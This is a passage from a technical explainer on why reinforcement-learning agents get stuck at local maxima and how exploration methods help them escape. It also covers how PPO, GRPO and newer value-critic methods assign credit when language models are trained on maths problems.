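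The paper that introduced MAGE tested whether TD learning gets the slopes right anyway. In a simulated pendulum task, a randomly initialised actor was held fixed while only its critic was trained, and a differentiable simulator provided the true slopes for comparison. The ordinary critic failed completely to predict them. MAGE also trains the critic on the slope of the TD error, and the critic trained this way predicted the slopes with steadily increasing accuracy. The experiment had only four runs, and it didn't measure how accurate the ordinary critic's values were.

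It is unclear how often slope errors trap an agent. D'Oro and Jaśkowski were surprised that ordinary methods learn reasonably good policies even when the critic's slopes are very different from the real ones. Training the critic on slopes alone didn't work because the training got stuck in local minima, so they had to keep the ordinary TD error in the training objective.

### A small reward nearby

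Suppose a corridor has two exits, and leaving by either one ends the episode. The near exit gives a reward of 1 on the agent's second step. The far exit is in the opposite direction and gives a reward of 10 on step 25. With γ = 0.9, the near exit is worth 0.90 and the far exit 10 × 0.9²⁴ = 0.80, so the best policy takes the near exit. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.99 and 7.86. The far exit becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.905.

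With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the small reward has solved the task as stated. V* has a peak at each exit because both give a reward, and an agent that climbs V* makes the right choice from every state. Whether this result is satisfactory depends on why the designer discounted rewards. If the discount represents a real 10% chance of the robot breaking down at each step, the agent has only about an 8% chance of surviving to collect the larger reward, and the near exit is the right choice. If the designer chose 0.9 only to speed up training and will judge the agent by its total reward, the objective is wrong and a better search won't help.

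With γ = 0.99, taking the small reward is a mistake, and V* now rises from the near exit to the far one. A learner can still settle on the small reward because it usually finds the near exit first. An agent that steps left or right at random leaves by the near exit in 25 of 27 episodes. Once the small rewards have raised its chance of stepping towards the near exit to 60%, it reaches the far exit only about once in 45,000 episodes.

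A higher discount factor doesn't always favour the distant reward. Suppose the agent can also stand still and collect 0.1 at every step. Doing this forever is worth 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99. Standing still beats the far exit in both cases.

### Local maxima and plateaus in the policy landscape

Even with a perfect critic, an actor that improves by small changes to its parameters can get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Two papers give conditions under which this can't happen.

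Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, first considered policies that have a separate probability for each action in each state. They proved that if no small change improves such a policy, it is optimal, provided that training episodes start in a wide enough range of states. The proof uses the fact that the gap between the best policy's return and the current policy's is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage, under the current policy, of the actions the best policy would take in the states it would visit. If the gap is positive, at least one of those states must have an action with a positive advantage. Making that action more likely raises the return, but only if the agent visits the state.

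The condition on starting states compares how often the best policy visits each state with how often training episodes start there. The ratio must be finite for every state. If the corridor agent always starts in state 1, the ratio is infinite for states 2 to 5. An agent that always steps left then never leaves state 1, and no small change to its policy has any first-order effect on its return. If episodes start equally often in all five states, stepping right from state 5 earns the reward immediately, and the agent can then learn to step right from state 4, then state 3, and so on back to state 1.

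This guarantee covers only the eventual outcome, which may take impractically many updates to reach. For the five-state corridor with γ = 0.9 and a ratio of 1, the upper bound is about 58 billion updates to come within 0.1 of the best return, even with exact gradients. The natural policy gradient, which rescales the updates to cancel the effect of how often the agent visits each state, needs at most 2,000, wherever the episodes start. But it requires the exact advantages in every state, which an agent that has never found the reward doesn't have.

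Most actors compute probabilities from exponentials of preferences, which flattens the landscape further because the slope for an action is proportional to the probability of choosing it. With two actions, the slope is about 1/2,500 as large when the policy picks the better one once in 10,000 times as when it picks each half the time. Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent still reaches the best policy in the limit if episodes can start in every state, but they suspected that this could take exponentially long.

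Slopes also shrink with distance from the reward. For the earlier agent that steps right with probability p and has just enough steps to get out, the chance of reward in a corridor of n states is pⁿ, so the slope is npⁿ⁻¹. At p = 0.25, the slope is about 0.02 for five states and 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for twenty. Agarwal and colleagues proved a similar result for a chain in which only one of four actions leads forward. If the policy chooses that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the slope in a long enough chain of length H is at most (1/3)^(H/4), which is less than 10⁻⁷¹ for H = 600. This is a plateau, the problem Barto considered more serious than local maxima. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve such chains with a manageable amount of experience, so the weakness is in following the gradient.

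True local maxima can arise when states share parameters. Bhandari and Russo (2019) give an example in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* with two states, left and right. In terms of reward, staying on the left gives −1 per step, staying on the right gives 0, and moving either way gives −2. The policy has one parameter, the probability θ of choosing right, which is the same in both states. With γ = 0.9 and episodes that start equally often on either side, the expected total discounted reward is −10.5 at θ = 0 and −1 at θ = 1, but it drops to about −13.3 near θ = 0.32. An agent that starts below that point therefore returns to θ = 0, because each time it moves right, it soon moves back and receives another −2.

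If each state had its own parameter, the agent could escape. It would first learn to stay on the right whenever it started there, and moving right from the left would then gain more reward than it lost. Bhandari and Russo call the missing property closure under policy improvement. Whenever the parameters can express a policy, they must also be able to express the policy that switches every state to its best action under the first policy's values. Being able to express the best policy isn't enough, since the parameter here can do that with θ = 1 and the agent can still get stuck. If a set of policies is closed in this way, the starting states cover the task, and the one-step improvement problem has no false optima, then the policy landscape has none either.

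A neural network, which shares its parameters among all states, seldom meets this condition exactly. Bhandari and Russo also bound the loss for sets of policies that nearly meet it, which suggests that a more flexible network is less likely to get stuck far below the best return. The earlier corridor with a reward of 0.2 at its left end had the same problem as the two-state example because p was the same in every state.

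### Telling the causes apart

Before looking for a cause, the developer should check that a better policy exists, for example by having a person or a hand-written program do the task. The following tests then help to separate the causes:

1. Recalculate the returns at different discounts. Take one episode from the stuck agent and one from the better route, and compute both discounted returns for several values of γ. If the agent's own episode scores higher at the training discount, it may not be stuck at all. This takes no new training.
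2. Compare predicted with actual return, as in any check of the critic, but start the episodes in and around the suspected trap. If the critic learned from shaped rewards, the returns must include them too. To test the slopes, change an action slightly and repeat the episode from the same state. In the steering example, a change from 0.1 to 0.11 raises the true value by 0.0039, while the critic predicts a fall of 0.0007.
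3. Start the agent beyond the trap. First run the current policy from there, then let the agent train from there. If it turns back, the potential, the critic or a shared parameter may be drawing it in. If it succeeds, the difficulty lies in getting past the trap.
4. Change the discount and retrain. If a small reward is the cause, a higher γ should eventually favour the larger one. But a higher γ also magnifies errors in the critic, as the rise in bias from 0.79 to 8.7 showed, so the developer should repeat test 2 afterwards. If lowering γ helps, the critic is the likelier cause.
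5. Train from several random seeds. A misleading potential tends to trap every run in the same place, while random errors in the critic produce traps in different places. Two or three runs are too few. If a third of runs escape, five runs will still all fail 13% of the time, and ten runs about 2% of the time.

The typical results are:

| Cause | Predicted and actual return | Start beyond the trap | Higher γ | Several seeds |
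|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential ignores obstacles | Often agree | Succeeds if no wall is in the way | Little change | Same trap |
| Critic is wrong | Heights or slopes disagree | May turn back | Often worse | Different traps |
| Small reward nearby | Agree | Finds the larger reward after training | Larger reward becomes better | Same trap, with some escapes |
| Policy landscape | Agree | Succeeds after training, unless states share too few parameters | Little change | All fail on a plateau, mixed results otherwise |

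These patterns are not conclusive, and an agent can have several problems at once. Changing the suspected cause directly gives stronger evidence. The developer can remove the potential and see whether the trap disappears, or freeze the actor and see whether further training brings the critic's predictions closer to the actual returns. If both the potential and the critic seem sound, testing a larger policy network can show whether shared parameters are the cause. If the larger network also fails but succeeds when episodes start nearer the goal, the agent probably isn't reaching the reward often enough to learn from it.

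## Escaping local maxima

The simplest ways to escape a local maximum change one setting of the learner, while the most demanding need a simulator that can return the agent to any earlier state. Each method helps with only some of the four causes of getting stuck: a potential that ignores obstacles, a critic that predicts value incorrectly, a small reward nearby, and peaks or plateaus in the policy landscape.

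### Action noise that persists

In the earlier U-shaped trap, an agent that explored with single random steps escaped only about once in 100 million tries. Repeating random steps works much better. Suppose that after each random step, the agent repeats it with probability 0.95. It still starts left with probability 0.025, but then continues left for four more steps with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, so it reaches the open end in about 1 in 49 tries.

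Repeating a randomly chosen action for several steps works best when the path out of a local maximum is straight, because each turn needs another lucky choice. The agent also repeats its mistakes, so near lava, repeating a random action five times is more dangerous than taking it once.

### Entropy bonuses

Noise of this kind sits outside the policy. An entropy bonus instead rewards the policy itself for staying random. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

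H = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The learner adds τH to the reward at every step, where τ sets the weight of the bonus.

Suppose one of two actions currently looks worse than the other by 0.5. Without an entropy bonus, gradient ascent pushes its probability towards zero. With a bonus of weight τ = 0.2, the probability settles at about 7.6%, so the agent keeps trying the action and can discover that it leads somewhere better. But if the action really is worse, the agent keeps making the mistake about 7.6% of the time. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) notes that the weight must shrink to zero, or the learner must drop the bonus, to avoid a biased final policy. Even a small weight can lower the return by up to τ log(number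 of actions)/(1 − γ). With four actions, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1.39, which is more than a goal reward of 1.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested an entropy bonus on a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They computed exact gradients to rule out noisy estimates as a cause of failure. Without the bonus, about 25% of random starting policies ended at the worse reward. With a bonus that faded during training, none did. Around the worse policy, none of the small changes they sampled raised the return, but many raised the return plus the bonus. In this experiment, the bonus helped by changing the shape of the policy landscape rather than by gathering better data.

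According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the entropy bonus generally does not turn the policy landscape into a single smooth hill unless its weight is unreasonably large. It also gives the search no direction; *SAGE* (2026) shows that in language-model training it only flattens the probabilities everywhere. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports little gain there, and attributes this to the huge number of possible responses and the small number of good ones. Li and colleagues similarly found that, with robots, a potential based on entropy did reasonably well on a simple poking task but much worse on harder ones.

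A task that penalizes every action is harder still, because doing nothing is then a local maximum. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) includes a pendulum task of this kind. SAC, an actor-critic method with an entropy bonus, did not reach the goal in any run, although it did well without the penalty. Adding an exploration objective that favors large TD errors made SAC perform robustly in both versions.

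### Optimistic starting values

Optimism gives the agent a reason to try actions it has not tried yet. For example, suppose an agent starts at the top left of a 2 × 2 grid. Moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0.1. Moving down leads to the bottom-left square, where moving right ends the episode with a reward of 1 and moving up returns the agent to the start. The agent learns action values by Q-learning, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. It always takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random.

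If all values start at 0, one visit to the small reward raises the value of "right" to 0.05. "Down" stays at 0, so the agent never tries it again. Five out of six such agents end up taking the small reward of 0.1 forever, because even an agent that has found the large reward once may choose the small one in the next episode, before the large reward's value has spread back to the start.

If all values start at 1 instead, a visit to the small reward lowers "right" to 0.55, while "down" stays at 1. So the agent goes down in the next episode and soon finds the large reward. "Down" settles at 0.9, and the agent never returns to the small reward.

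Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014) point out in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* that optimistic initialization requires the designer to know the scale of the rewards. The small reward would still trap an agent with starting values of 0.05, while an agent with starting values of 100 would spend many episodes lowering its estimates. An optimistic agent also tries dangerous actions, because it has no evidence against them.

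Neural networks need a different version. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, showed that high starting predictions don't last, because training on visited states also changes the predictions for unvisited ones. They keep the optimism outside the network by adding a bonus to each action value:

Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state. With C = 1 and M = 2, the bonus is 1 for an untried action, 0.25 after one try and 0.11 after two. The agent uses the raised values both to choose actions and to compute TD targets, so it also returns to states with untried actions. An ordinary novelty reward lacks this effect because the agent receives it only after taking the action. In tasks where the goal is hard to find, the method beat versions of DQN that relied on such rewards.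 However, it needs a way to count similar images as the same state, which is itself difficult.

### Sibling Rivalry

Optimism makes the agent try everything, which takes too long in a large maze. A distance to the goal narrows the search but creates traps. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, introduced a method called Sibling Rivalry that uses the distance and pushes the agent away from the traps. It works as follows:

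1. Run the current policy twice from the same start towards the same goal.
2. Give an attempt a reward of 1 if it reached the goal. Otherwise, take its final distance from the other attempt's end point, subtract its final distance from the goal, and use the result as the reward, or 0 if the result is positive.
3. Train on the attempt that ended farther from the goal. Train on the closer one only if it reached the goal or if the two ended within a set distance ε (epsilon) of each other.
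4. Update the policy and repeat.

In the U-shaped trap, two attempts that stop at the closed end, two squares from the goal, each get −2. If one of them instead ends outside the U, five squares from both the goal and the closed end, it gets 5 − 5 = 0. A plain distance reward would give it −5, which is worse than the −2 for stopping in the trap. The attempt at the closed end would now also get 0, but the method leaves it out of training because it ended closer to the goal. The trap can therefore be located from the policy's own attempts, because the better ones keep ending there.

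Trott and colleagues ran each method five times in a maze with several dead ends. PPO with a plain distance reward never reached the goal, while PPO with Sibling Rivalry found it in every run. Hindsight experience replay (HER), which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended, found the goal in one run. ICM, a curiosity method that rewards the agent for failing to predict the effects of its actions, found the goal less reliably than Sibling Rivalry. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, Sibling Rivalry succeeded where the plain distance reward failed, and ICM found a path in two of five runs.

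The bit-flipping task has a local maximum even though no obstacle blocks the best route. The agent moves over a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, all off at first, and switches pixels to match a target picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. No step on the best route increases it, but an untrained agent's random switches usually do. If the target has ten lit pixels out of 169, a random switch is wrong 94% of the time. PPO with the distance reward therefore learned not to switch pixels. PPO with Sibling Rivalry learned the task. HER learned it quickly too, and DQN learned it gradually because its action noise kept it switching pixels. This local maximum is in the policy landscape, and the distance is a good guide for an agent that can already pick the right pixels.

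Sibling Rivalry needs two full attempts for each comparison, control over starts and goals, and a measure of distance. In the longest U-shaped mazes it worked only with a carefully chosen ε.

### Removing a shaping reward

Sibling Rivalry also stops shaping the reward once both attempts reach the goal. Each attempt then gets a reward of 1, regardless of the distances. A designer can phase out other shaping rewards by multiplying them by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training.

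In the corridor with a bonus of 0.5 for each step right, lowering the bonus's weight below 0.42 makes leaving the best policy, because it brings the bonus under the limit of about 0.21. But an agent that has learned to pace all the time never reaches the exit, so removing the bonus leaves it on a plateau. Removing the bonus before the agent has found the exit is no better. It makes more sense to lower the weight as the success rate on the primary reward rises than to follow a fixed timetable.

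Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so removing it is useful mainly when a potential helps early and hinders later, as the misleading potential did in the mountain car task. The critic's value for each state s is lower by Φ(s) under shaping, so when the shaping stops, the program should add Φ(s) to each prediction. Otherwise the critic has to learn the difference from experience, and the actor gets misleading TD errors in the meantime.

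### Novelty search

If distance to the goal is a bad guide, the learner can ignore it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. Evolution would normally keep and mutate the networks that end closest to the goal. Novelty search instead keeps those that end somewhere new. A network's novelty is the average distance from its end point to the nearest end points of other current networks and earlier ones stored in an archive. As more networks end in the same dead end, the novelty score for ending there falls.

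The experiment used two mazes, with 40 runs per method and up to 250,000 trials per run. In the easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for the distance score. In the harder maze, where the robot must first move far away from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs and the distance score in 3. Selecting networks at random succeeded in 4, so the distance score did no better than random selection.

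Novelty search can fail in a large space, where an agent can do endless new things that are of no use. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the harder maze, so that the robot could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the distance score. But describing each robot by 200 points along its path (400 numbers) instead of one end point did not noticeably slow the search. The length of the description seems to matter less than how easily the robot can find new but useless behaviour.

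The designer still contributes knowledge by choosing what counts as different. End points suit a maze because the goal is a place. If the robot had to carry an object, end points alone would not distinguish a robot with the object from one without it.

### Go-Explore

Novelty search reaches new places by mutating a whole policy, and may lose the ability to reach them again. Go-Explore stores the places themselves. Its designers' paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021), argues that ordinary agents forget how to reach promising states, or fail to get back to them because they explore on the way. An agent that has four possible actions and acts at random one time in ten repeats a precise route of 100 steps only about once in 2,400 attempts.

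The program groups similar states it has reached into cells and keeps an archive of these cells, with the best known route to each. It picks a cell, favouring promising ones, restores the simulator to the state saved for that cell, and explores from there with random actions. In Atari games it explores for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time. It then adds any new cells to the archive and replaces stored routes when it finds better ones.

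The best-known test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that often requires hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same rules and 4,753 for an average human. When the researchers defined cells by the room, position, level and keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. In a simulated task where a robot arm puts an object on a shelf, PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. Policies trained from Go-Explore's routes succeeded in 99% of trials.

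These results depend on restoring saved states, which a real robot can't do. The stored routes are fixed lists of actions that fail if anything changes, so a second, compute-intensive phase must train a policy from them. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that returns to cells with a learned goal-reaching policy. With the same hand-chosen features, it averaged 97,728 points, far below the version that restores states, although its scores were still rising when training stopped.

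### Starting near the goal

A designer who already knows where the goal is can skip the search for it. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa et al., 2017) describes this approach. The agent first trains from states next to the goal. The program then takes random steps from those states to find slightly more distant ones, and it chooses starting states based on the agent's performance.

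Suppose a task takes 20 steps, only one of four actions is right at each step, and a wrong action ends the episode. An agent acting randomly from the beginning succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. If it instead starts one step from the goal, and the start moves back a step each time it learns the right action, it needs about four attempts per step, or about 80 in all. Moving the start in this way addresses plateaus, and it follows from the condition in Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee that episodes must start in a wide enough range of states.

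*Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) points out that random steps away from the goal may miss states that are hard to reach, so it takes starting states from a recorded demonstration instead. Go-Explore also does this in its second phase, using its own routes as the demonstrations. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn that the starting states at any one stage may be unrepresentative, causing the policy to overfit to them or the curriculum to expand slowly. They train several actor-critic pairs in parallel and periodically swap the critics, which improved performance in their tests.

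### Looking ahead with a model

An agent with a model of the task can find higher values beyond a false peak without moving. Suppose the critic's predictions for the corridor are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and the agent is in state 2 and can wait as well as move. With γ = 0.9 and one step of look-ahead, waiting is worth 0.45 and moving right is worth 0.27, so the agent waits. With two steps, moving right twice is worth 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.49 and waiting twice is worth 0.41, so the agent moves right.

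The look-ahead must be longer than the dip, and it fails if the model is wrong, as it did for the worm-hunting bird whose model left out the walls. The computation needed also grows quickly with the length of the look-ahead. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million plans of 10 steps and a trillion of 20. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the archive method, notes that UCT, a strong tree-search method, scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge because the game has too many states to search.

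### A comparison on common tasks

In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) ran several of these approaches on 189 small two-dimensional worlds with mazes, bottlenecks and closed chambers, giving each method a million steps per world. RND, another curiosity method, rewards states where a trained network still fails to match the output of a fixed random network.

| Method | Worlds where it found the goal |
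|---|---|
| PPO | 3 of 189 |
| PPO with RND | 4 of 189 |
| PPO with ICM | 49 of 143 completed |
| Go-Explore | 152 of 189 |
| TopoExplore | 167 of 189 |

TopoExplore extends Go-Explore by looking for unvisited regions that are completely surrounded by visited cells. It returns more often to the cells around such a region until it gets in or has tried each cell enough times. Where both methods found the goal, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore took 186,000. On Montezuma's Revenge, where such regions are rare, the basic version of TopoExplore did not improve the score.

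Go-Explore therefore remains a strong method, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The archive methods could restore saved states, while PPO had to walk from the start each time. A world also counted as solved if any training episode reached the goal, which is easier than learning a reliable policy. Carlson designed both the worlds and TopoExplore, so an independent test would be useful. The comparison did not include Sibling Rivalry or novelty search, and the evidence for them still comes mainly from a few mazes.

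### Matching remedies to causes

The remedies for a small reward nearby assume that the larger reward is worth more at the training discount.

| Cause | Try first | If that fails | Main requirement of the second remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential ignores obstacles | Persistent noise, or fading out the shaping | Sibling Rivalry, or novelty search in an enclosed space | Control of starts and goals, or a good measure of difference |
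| Critic underrates an untried route | Optimistic values or a count-based bonus | Looking ahead past the error | An accurate model |
| Small reward nearby | Optimistic values or a fading entropy bonus | Go-Explore | Saved states or a goal-reaching policy |
| Peak in the policy landscape | A fading entropy bonus | More varied starts and a larger policy network | Control of starts |
| Plateau in the policy landscape | Starting near the goal, if its location is known | Go-Explore to find the goal, then training backwards from it | Saved states or a goal-reaching policy |

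## Value predictions and process rewards in language models

A language model working on a maths problem is in much the same position as an agent in a long corridor. It may write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before a checking program compares its final answer with the correct one. Developers train many reasoning models on this signal alone, so they also need a way to work out which steps deserve credit.

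### Text as a series of states

The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action adds the next token or, in some systems, a longer segment. The reward is 0 until the response ends, then 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually don't discount this reward. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer 1,000 tokens away would be worth about 0.00004. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that without a discount, the value of a partial response is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly.

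Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem. It then takes three steps:

- It sets up the right equation, which raises the chance to 0.7. Credit: +0.3.
- It drops a minus sign, which lowers the chance to 0.2. Credit: −0.5.
- It notices the mistake, corrects it and gives the right answer, so the value becomes 1. Credit: +0.8.

Each credit is a TD error, and the credits sum to 0.6, the outcome (1) minus the first prediction (0.4). *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this total as a budget that a training method has to distribute over the tokens. If the model had left its mistake uncorrected and answered wrongly, the last step's credit would have been −0.2 and the total −0.4. The step that drops the minus sign gets a credit of −0.5 in both cases.

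Many systems set λ to 1 in their advantage estimates, so each step's credit is the outcome minus the value predicted before that step. The three steps then get credits of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. The second step, the mistake, gets positive credit here because the model recovered from it. But 80% of the continuations after the mistake end in a wrong answer, and its credit is then −0.7, so its average credit is still −0.5.

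### Chance of success instead of distance

As in the corridor with γ = 1, the value landscape is flat wherever success is equally likely, whether the answer is ten or ten thousand tokens away. Routine algebra that the model never gets wrong therefore receives no credit, even though the solution requires it. Pointless repetition is neither credited nor penalized.

The earlier argument about false peaks now guarantees only that some continuation is at least as good as the present response, not that one is strictly better. This is still enough to rule out a peak surrounded entirely by lower values when the values are correct. A developer who wants short solutions has to add a penalty for length, because the value is no higher for shorter solutions.

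### PPO and GRPO

PPO, the actor-critic method used in the MiniGrid experiments, trains a critic alongside the language model. For each token it compares the probability under the current model with the probability when the model wrote it. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A is the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the token has become 20% more likely. In the undiscounted case with λ = 1, the advantage of token t is

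A = R − V(state before token t)

where R is the outcome, 0 or 1.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the clipped objective but has no critic. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and every token of response i gets the same advantage:

A = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

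If four of ten responses are correct, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Every token of a correct response gets a credit of +1.22, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.82. In the example above, the dropped minus sign gets the same +1.22 as the step that corrected it. If all ten responses are correct or all ten are wrong, no token gets credit and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

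GRPO can still penalize a mistake on average. If many responses contained the same mistake, only 20% would recover, and the average credit for the mistake would be 0.2 × 1.22 − 0.8 × 0.82, or about −0.41. But long responses seldom share whole steps, so GRPO may need many samples to reach this average.

### Why many developers dropped the critic

A critic for a language model is usually another language model of similar size that outputs a single number, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Its predictions also have to be updated as the policy changes, which happens at every update. Comparing ten finished responses is much simpler and has worked about as well in practice.

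In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger critic would solve the problem. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. They trained each size with ten random seeds and measured the true values by sampling several continuations from each partial response. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and the error varied sharply between seeds at every size.

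The TPPO study found a more specific weakness in a PPO critic, which did no better than a coin toss at identifying whether a stretch of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of success. At five points in training, Wang and colleagues took responses to 64 prompts, cut each response at nine places and sampled 128 continuations from each cut to estimate the chance of success. The critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, the chance of success fell by 0.992 after the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

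The training targets may be part of the reason. Every partial response in a correct solution has a target of 1, including the one that ends in a dropped minus sign. A critic can do fairly well on these targets by estimating how hard the problem is, without detecting where the solution went wrong.

### A critic that adds up evidence

TPPO gives the critic a structure suited to tracking changes. It relies on Bayes' rule, which takes a simple form in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

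new odds = old odds × (probability of the token in successful responses / probability of the token in failed ones)

Both probabilities are for responses that continue from the same point. In the example, the first step raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, so the odds rose from 0.67 to 2.33. That step must therefore be 3.5 times as common in responses that succeed as in those that fail. The dropped minus sign lowered the odds from 2.33 to 0.25, so that error must be about nine times as common in responses that fail as in those that succeed.

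Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. It learns from final outcomes alone, like an ordinary critic, and needs no extra samples or labels. The rest of PPO stays the same.

These are the average scores on seven maths tests, with eight sampled responses per training prompt:

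| Model | Before training | GRPO | PPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.1% | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |

Better tracking may not be the main cause of these large gains. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained only the critics, the TPPO critic got the direction of change right 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic with the same loss function. During full training, it led the PPO critic by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points at the last four checkpoints. TPPO also predicted the level of each value more accurately, which matters directly with λ = 1 because the level is the baseline. Its smaller updates and a policy that stayed random for longer may also have helped.

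The PPO baseline was sometimes weak. In an experiment on scientific coding, ordinary PPO lowered the model's score on one programming benchmark from 61.9% to 57.6%, while TPPO raised it to 73.1%. The drop under PPO therefore accounts for 4.3 points of TPPO's 15.5-point lead.

### A critic that reasons before it answers

Shan and colleagues suspect that ordinary critics fail because they have to produce a value in one pass through the network, which allows only a fixed number of computational steps. Finding out whether a partial proof can still succeed may require working through it. This is a worst-case argument from complexity theory, so it doesn't show that typical maths problems exceed the limit, but it would explain why the larger critics did no better.

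Their method, GenAC, uses a language model that writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the model being trained and that model's recent average score. The critic is itself trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

1 − (outcome − prediction)²

If the model predicts 0.7, it gets a reward of 0.91 when the answer is right and 0.51 when it is wrong. Its average reward is highest when its prediction equals the true probability, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

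The reasoning critics had lower errors than the standard ones at every size, and they improved with size. The reasoning critic also picked the best of eight possible next segments 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the standard critic and 12.5% for guessing. Both still perform poorly. On familiar problems, the reasoning critic's mean squared error was 0.053, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.23, as large as many of the changes it is supposed to detect.

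Simply prompting GPT-5 for the same predictions gave a mean squared error of 0.129, much worse than the trained critic's 0.051. A value depends on the policy being evaluated, so GPT-5 had to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter model would manage to finish a solution, even though GPT-5 may have seen at once how to finish it.

In training, the improvement was modest. GenAC averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for a version of PPO with a pretrained standard critic and 50.2% for GRPO. It was not the best method on two of the six. GenAC also uses about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as standard PPO, so a fair test would give the less demanding methods the same total computation. However, its lead was still growing late in training and held up in repeated runs.

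### Values without a separate critic

OPPO updates odds by the same rule but gets its evidence from the correct answer. The evidence for each token of a response is the ratio between the token's probability when the prompt includes the answer and its probability when the prompt does not. The starting chance is (k + 1)/(G + 2), where k is the number of correct responses in a group of G. With three correct out of eight, this is 0.4.

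The ratio is an approximation, because the second probability covers all responses, not just failures. In the example, the first step is 3.5 times as likely in successes as in failures. With a 40% chance of success, it is 1.75 times as likely in successes as in responses overall. Even if knowing the answer made the model write exactly as it does when it succeeds, OPPO would raise the chance of success from 40% to 54% instead of 70%.

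The sign of each token's credit also proved unreliable, so Li and colleagues keep only the size and take the sign from the outcome. As a result, the dropped minus sign in a correct response still gets positive credit, and the credits no longer add up to the outcome minus the first prediction. But the method scored 49.5% on AIME 2024, a demanding school competition, with this step and 43.0% without it. GRPO scored 46.4%.

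AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3.1 points is about one problem. The results by response length are more informative. On a set of 500 maths problems, OPPO raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.2% for responses of up to 256 tokens and from 52.0% to 62.8% for those of more than 1,024. A larger gain on longer responses is expected, because credit assignment should matter most there. A version that used a 32-billion-parameter model to compute the evidence did even better, but it also passes on some of the larger model's knowledge.

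Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, obtain values from the policy itself. They start from a model that maximises reward but pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a frozen reference model. If its policy is the best possible under this penalty, then for every token

β × [log(probability now / probability in the reference) − average of this log ratio] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the TD error, so a token that the trained model favours much more than the reference did must be a good one. VIMPO trains the model so that the left-hand sides, summed over a whole response, equal the outcome minus the group's average reward, which would be 0.6 in the three-step example. VIMPO also uses the individual terms as advantages in a PPO update.

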